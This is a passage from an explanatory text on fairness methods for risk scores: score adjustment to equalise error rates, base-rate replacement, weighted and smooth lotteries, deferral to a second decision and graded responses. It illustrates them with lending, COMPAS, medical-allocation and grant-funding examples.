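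It also cannot remove the part of a gap that comes from base rates, which accounts for most of the difference between groups A and B.

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar used a US household survey with more than 1,800 facts about each person to measure the effect of extra information. They predicted who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later, and imagined a lender that approves people with a score above about 0.9. They compared people educated beyond secondary school with everyone else. The last column of the table shows their correction for equal detection rates.

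| | Sensitive facts left out | All facts | All facts, equal detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, more educated | 60.3% | 79.5% | 72.7% |
| Detection rate, less educated | 51.8% | 66.1% | 72.7% |
| False positive rate, more educated | 20.2% | 34.1% | 29.9% |
| False positive rate, less educated | 23.0% | 25.5% | 33.9% |
| Lender's average loss | 0.591 | 0.517 | 0.532 |

Using all the facts helped reliable applicants in both groups and cut the lender's loss by an eighth. But the more educated group gained more, so the gap in detection rates grew from 8.5 to 13.4 percentage points. Some of the added facts were demographic, and a real lender might not be allowed to use them.

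### Changing the scores to equalise errors

The correction in the last column keeps one cut-off for everyone and adjusts the scores until that cut-off produces the equality the developer wants. This method can equalise both error rates and has two stages.

In the first stage, the developer looks for the pair of error rates with the lowest expected cost. Both groups must be able to reach the pair, and calibrated scores must be able to produce it at the cut-off t. For a group with base rate p, the second requirement means that

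detection rate / false positive rate ≥ [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − p)/p], and

(1 − false positive rate) / false negative rate > [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − t)/t].

These inequalities restate the earlier condition in terms of error rates. The share of people with the outcome must be at least t among those who get a yes and below t among those who get a no. The first requirement is hardest to meet in the group with the lowest base rate, and the second is hardest to meet in the group with the highest.

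In the main example, with a cut-off of 0.5, the detection rate must be at least 2.33 times the false positive rate. The best pair under equalised odds, 56.7% and 25.7%, falls just short of this ratio. The best pair that meets it is 50% and 21.4%, which gives 657 total errors instead of 655.

In the second stage, the developer changes people's scores as little as possible while keeping them calibrated. In group B, the 50 people at 0.8, the 50 at 0.6 and 200 of the 250 at 0.4 get a new score of 0.5. Half of these 300 people have the outcome, so the new score is calibrated. The other 50 people at 0.4, chosen at random, keep their score and get a no.

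An official who uses these scores doesn't need to know anyone's group and has no reason to depart from the cut-off. But the official can no longer tell a person in B with an 80% chance of the outcome from one with a 40% chance. Anyone who could see the original scores would make fewer mistakes by using them. A yes is also weaker evidence of the outcome in B, where 50% of those who get a yes have the outcome, compared with 70% in A.

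The developer has to know the cut-off in advance. If the cut-off is uncertain, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar suggest keeping all the new scores outside a range around its likely value, which requires larger changes to the scores. In their lending test, equalising detection rates raised the lender's loss by 0.015, about a fifth of what the lender had gained from the extra facts.

### Replacing scores with the base rate

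*On Fairness and Calibration* describes a simpler procedure, which equalises average scores instead of decisions. In the group whose scores have the smaller average error, it replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because the outcome occurs at that same rate among randomly chosen members.

The error might be, for example, how far people with the outcome score below 1 on average. If it is e₁ in the group with the larger error and e₂ in the other, the share of the other group to replace is

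(e₁ − e₂) / (e₀ − e₂),

where e₀ is the error that group would have if everyone in it had the base rate as a score.

For D and C, the errors are 0.48 and 0.32, and e₀ is 0.5. The share is 0.16/0.18, so 889 of the 1,000 people in C would get a score of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, 444 people in C would lose their yes, and nobody in D would gain one. The decisions would still not quite match, because 56 people in C would keep their yes.

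The researchers who devised the procedure call their findings "unsettling". The procedure achieves equality only by making the scores worse for one group, and the institution ignores information about people chosen at random. The researchers also prove that, if the original scores cannot be improved, any calibrated scores that equalise this kind of error must have at least as much error on average as theirs.

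The procedure sometimes cannot work. In the main example, people without the outcome have an average score of 0.42 in A and 0.26 in B. Replacing scores in B can raise that 0.26 to at most the base rate of 0.30, which is still below 0.42. The researchers had the same problem when they tried to equalise false positives for Black and White defendants in the COMPAS data. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar could equalise error rates in that data because they only had to equalise decisions at one cut-off, rather than average scores.

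In census income data, the procedure equalised false negatives for women and men but widened the difference in false positives. It changed little in heart disease data, where the researchers compared a weighted sum of both errors that was already nearly equal for middle-aged and older adults. For COMPAS, they recommend collecting more data or more relevant facts about Black defendants. That would probably leave much of the gap, since Corbett-Davies and Goel's model already ranked Black and White defendants about equally well.

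### Lotteries weighted by score

An institution can also keep accurate scores and use them to set each person's chance of a yes, for example by making the chance equal to the score. A person with score s then has a margin complement of 1 − s with probability s and −s with probability 1 − s, which averages to zero. Rounding therefore adds nothing to the expected gap in selection rates between groups, which equals the gap in their average scores.

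In the main example, this rule gives a yes to 800 people on average. The table compares it with giving 800 places to the people with the highest scores, using a lottery to break ties. A's figure comes first in each pair.

| 800 places | Highest scores first | Chance equal to score |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 61%, 19% | 50%, 30% |
| False positive rate | 45%, 12% | 42%, 26% |
| False negative rate | 23%, 65% | 42%, 61% |
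| Positive predictive value | 63%, 56% | 58%, 39% |
| Places that go to people with the outcome | 490 | 408 |

The lottery halves the gap in selection rates and roughly halves both error-rate gaps, without using anyone's group membership. But the gap in positive predictive values grows from 7 percentage points to 20, and 82 fewer places go to people with the outcome.

The main objection to lotteries is that the institution knowingly makes mistakes it could have avoided. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, defend lotteries with an argument from the philosopher John Broome. When several people have a claim to something that only one can have, a lottery respects the claims of those who miss out by giving them a chance. Suppose one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has a 49% chance.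 It seems unfair for the second patient to have no chance of getting the kidney when their claims are almost equal.

The argument for a lottery is weaker when some claims are much stronger than others. If two patients' chances of survival are 99% and 1%, a weighted lottery would occasionally give the kidney to the second patient, which the philosopher Brad Hooker would regard as very unfair to the first. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and holding a lottery only among those near the cut-off.

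One study tested partly randomised selection on the records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, using a hypothetical job-search programme with places for a quarter of them. When the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of those selected stayed unemployed for at least a year. Giving half the places to the people with the highest scores and the other half by weighted lottery to people near the cut-off lowered this share by only 0.8 percentage points.

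A second method did better by using disagreement between models. The researchers trained 11 models on different samples of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all the models ranked in the top quarter. Everyone else's chance of a place depended on how many models ranked them there. With one type of model, this method put 32% of the places into a lottery and lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery of the same size near the cut-off.

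Jain and colleagues also reply that some of the lost accuracy may not be real, because the scores are uncertain. This argument holds for people whose scores change from one model to the next. But a lottery across the full range of calibrated scores would still produce fewer correct decisions on average, because it would choose some people with lower scores over people with higher ones.

Lotteries have another advantage when many institutions rely on the same scores. If every employer buys the same hiring software and uses a cut-off, the same applicants may be rejected everywhere, but separate lotteries would give them a new chance with each employer. Jain and colleagues do not extend their argument for lotteries to criminal justice, where a court should judge each defendant separately, not in competition with others.

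### What happened when institutions used lotteries

In the winter of 2021–22, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center had 450 doses of a drug to prevent COVID-19 and 10,834 eligible patients with severely weakened immune systems. It allocated the doses by weighted lottery, giving patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods two entries and everyone else one (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023, *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*). The weights came from a neighbourhood index, not from a prediction of each patient's risk, and state guidance did not allow the hospital to consider race.

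Patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods won 29% of the doses in the weighted lottery and Black patients won 9%, compared with an expected 17% and 7% in an unweighted one. But the fairer draw did not lead to fairer treatment. Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug, because many declined it or did not answer the phone. Those treated included 118 of the 402 White winners and only 3 of the 41 Black winners.

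Research funders use lotteries too. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports on small grants awarded since 2022. Assessors check whether each application meets a minimum standard, and a lottery then selects from the roughly 60% that do. Researchers of Asian heritage received 17% of awards under the new system, up from 11%, and Black researchers received 3%, up from 2%.

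Most of this change seems to come from who applied. The Asian share of applications rose from 13% to 19% and the Black share from 3% to 4%, so each group's share of awards stayed as far below its share of applications as before. Since the lottery treats all qualifying applicants alike, the remaining difference must come from the assessors' decisions, chance or rounding in the published figures. Total applications rose by about 70%, so the lottery may still have encouraged more people to apply.

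### Replacing the jump with a slope

The British Academy's minimum standard is still a cut-off, because applicants just below it have no chance of funding while those just above it enter the lottery. Other funders use two cut-offs. They fund the best applications automatically, reject the weakest and hold a lottery for the rest, so the chance of funding jumps at both cut-offs.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested two existing lottery designs on reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Changing one reviewer's score by a single point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They propose a rule in which the chance rises steadily with the score:

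chance = w × score + b, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1.

The institution chooses the slope w, then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of places. With 800 places in the main example, a slope of 1 makes each person's chance equal to their score. A steeper slope makes the lottery behave more like a cut-off. A slope of 2 gives chances of about 3%, 43%, 83% and 100% at the four scores. On average, 473 places then go to people with the outcome, close to the maximum of 490, but the gap in selection rates is 37 percentage points, close to the 42 points under the highest-scores-first rule.

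Small and colleagues apply the same idea to equalised odds. The usual method sets two cut-offs for a group and gives everyone between them the same chance, so White applicants with credit scores of 25 and 49.5 were equally likely to get a loan. Small and colleagues replace this constant chance with one that rises along a curve from 0 at the lower cut-off to 1 at the upper one. They choose the cut-offs and the curve's shape so that error rates still match across groups.

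Under the new curves, the applicant at 49.5 is between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one at 25. In both the credit and COMPAS data, accuracy for every group with a curve stayed within 0.03 percentage points of the old method's.

However, the curves differ between groups, so people with the same score in different groups still have different chances, and the legal problems with separate cut-offs remain. The group with the least informative scores (Hispanic borrowers in the credit data and Black men in the COMPAS data) has no curve and still faces a single cut-off, with the same sudden jump as before.

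### Sending cases to a second decision

Instead of drawing lots, an institution can leave some cases to another decision-maker. Canetti and colleagues consider two ways to choose these cases. In the first, the institution decides yes for scores above an upper cut-off and no for scores below a lower one, and defers everyone in between. With suitable cut-offs for each group, this can equalise both predictive values among the people whose cases the institution decides itself.

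In the main example, the institution could say yes to people at 0.8, no to people at 0.2, and defer the decision for everyone else. The positive predictive value would be 80% and the false omission rate 20% in both groups. But it would defer 60% of A and only 30% of B. Among the people it decided on, the false negative rate would be 20% in A and 76% in B.

The second method also equalises error rates. It defers decisions on some people at each score until those who remain have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Any single cut-off then gives both groups the same error rates and predictive values.

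To do this in the main example, the institution could defer 450 people from each group.

| Score | Deferred from A | Deferred from B | Left in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 450 | 200 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 0 | 250 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 0 | 50 |

Many of the deferred cases are not uncertain. Everyone the institution defers from B has the lowest score, and a third of the people it defers from A have the highest. The second decision-maker also gets a harder version of the original problem, because 64% of the people deferred from A have the outcome, compared with 20% of those from B. The equality covers only the people decided at the first stage. Unless the second decision is perfect, different base rates still prevent the whole process from equalising all four measures.

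The results on the COMPAS data are similar. The first method deferred fewer than 20% of defendants, but was much stricter with Black defendants than with White ones. The second method deferred about 25% when it took equal shares from both groups, and most of those deferred had very high or very low scores. When it deferred only White defendants, the total was also about 25%, which included two thirds of the White defendants. When it deferred only Black defendants, the total was 36%.

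Deferral helps most when the second decision is more accurate and waiting does little harm, as with a cheap, reliable medical test. It may help less with a bail hearing, because judges make mistakes too and the defendant may stay in jail until the hearing. Canetti and colleagues point out that the same delay can harm some people more than others. For instance, a poorer loan applicant may be less able to wait for the money.

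### Graded responses

Some responses can vary in amount. A hospital can offer a phone call, a nurse's visit or a full programme of care, and a lender can vary the size of a loan. If each person in the main example received a share of the full help equal to their score, the average share would be 50% in A and 30% in B. The gap is the same as in the lottery where each person's chance equals their score, but the amount of help each person receives doesn't depend on luck.

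A few levels of help can achieve part of this. Suppose people below 0.3 get no help, people from 0.3 up to 0.7 get half, and everyone else gets full help. The average amount of help is then 50% in A and 20% in B, a gap of 30 percentage points instead of the 40 with a single cut-off of 0.5.

Graded responses do not remove the imbalance that Kleinberg and colleagues identified. If help is proportional to the score, people without the outcome receive on average 42% of full help in group A and 26% in group B, because those are their average scores.

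A graded response also makes economic sense only if reducing the help cuts the benefit by proportionally less than the cost. If half the help has half the cost and half the benefit, the cheapest policy is still to give full help above a single cut-off and none below it. But suppose half the help provides 70% of the benefit, and full help would be worth its cost from a score of 0.5. Half help is then the best choice for scores from about 0.36 to 0.83, and full help is best above that. In the main example, everyone with a score of 0.4 or higher would get half help.

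Levels can also create new jumps, as Kentucky's risk labels did for defendants on either side of a boundary. Showing judges the score itself would have removed the labels' boundaries. But judges would still have had the discretion that produced most of the racial gap, including the freedom to apply their own cut-offs. Albright's study did not test how judges would have responded to seeing the score.
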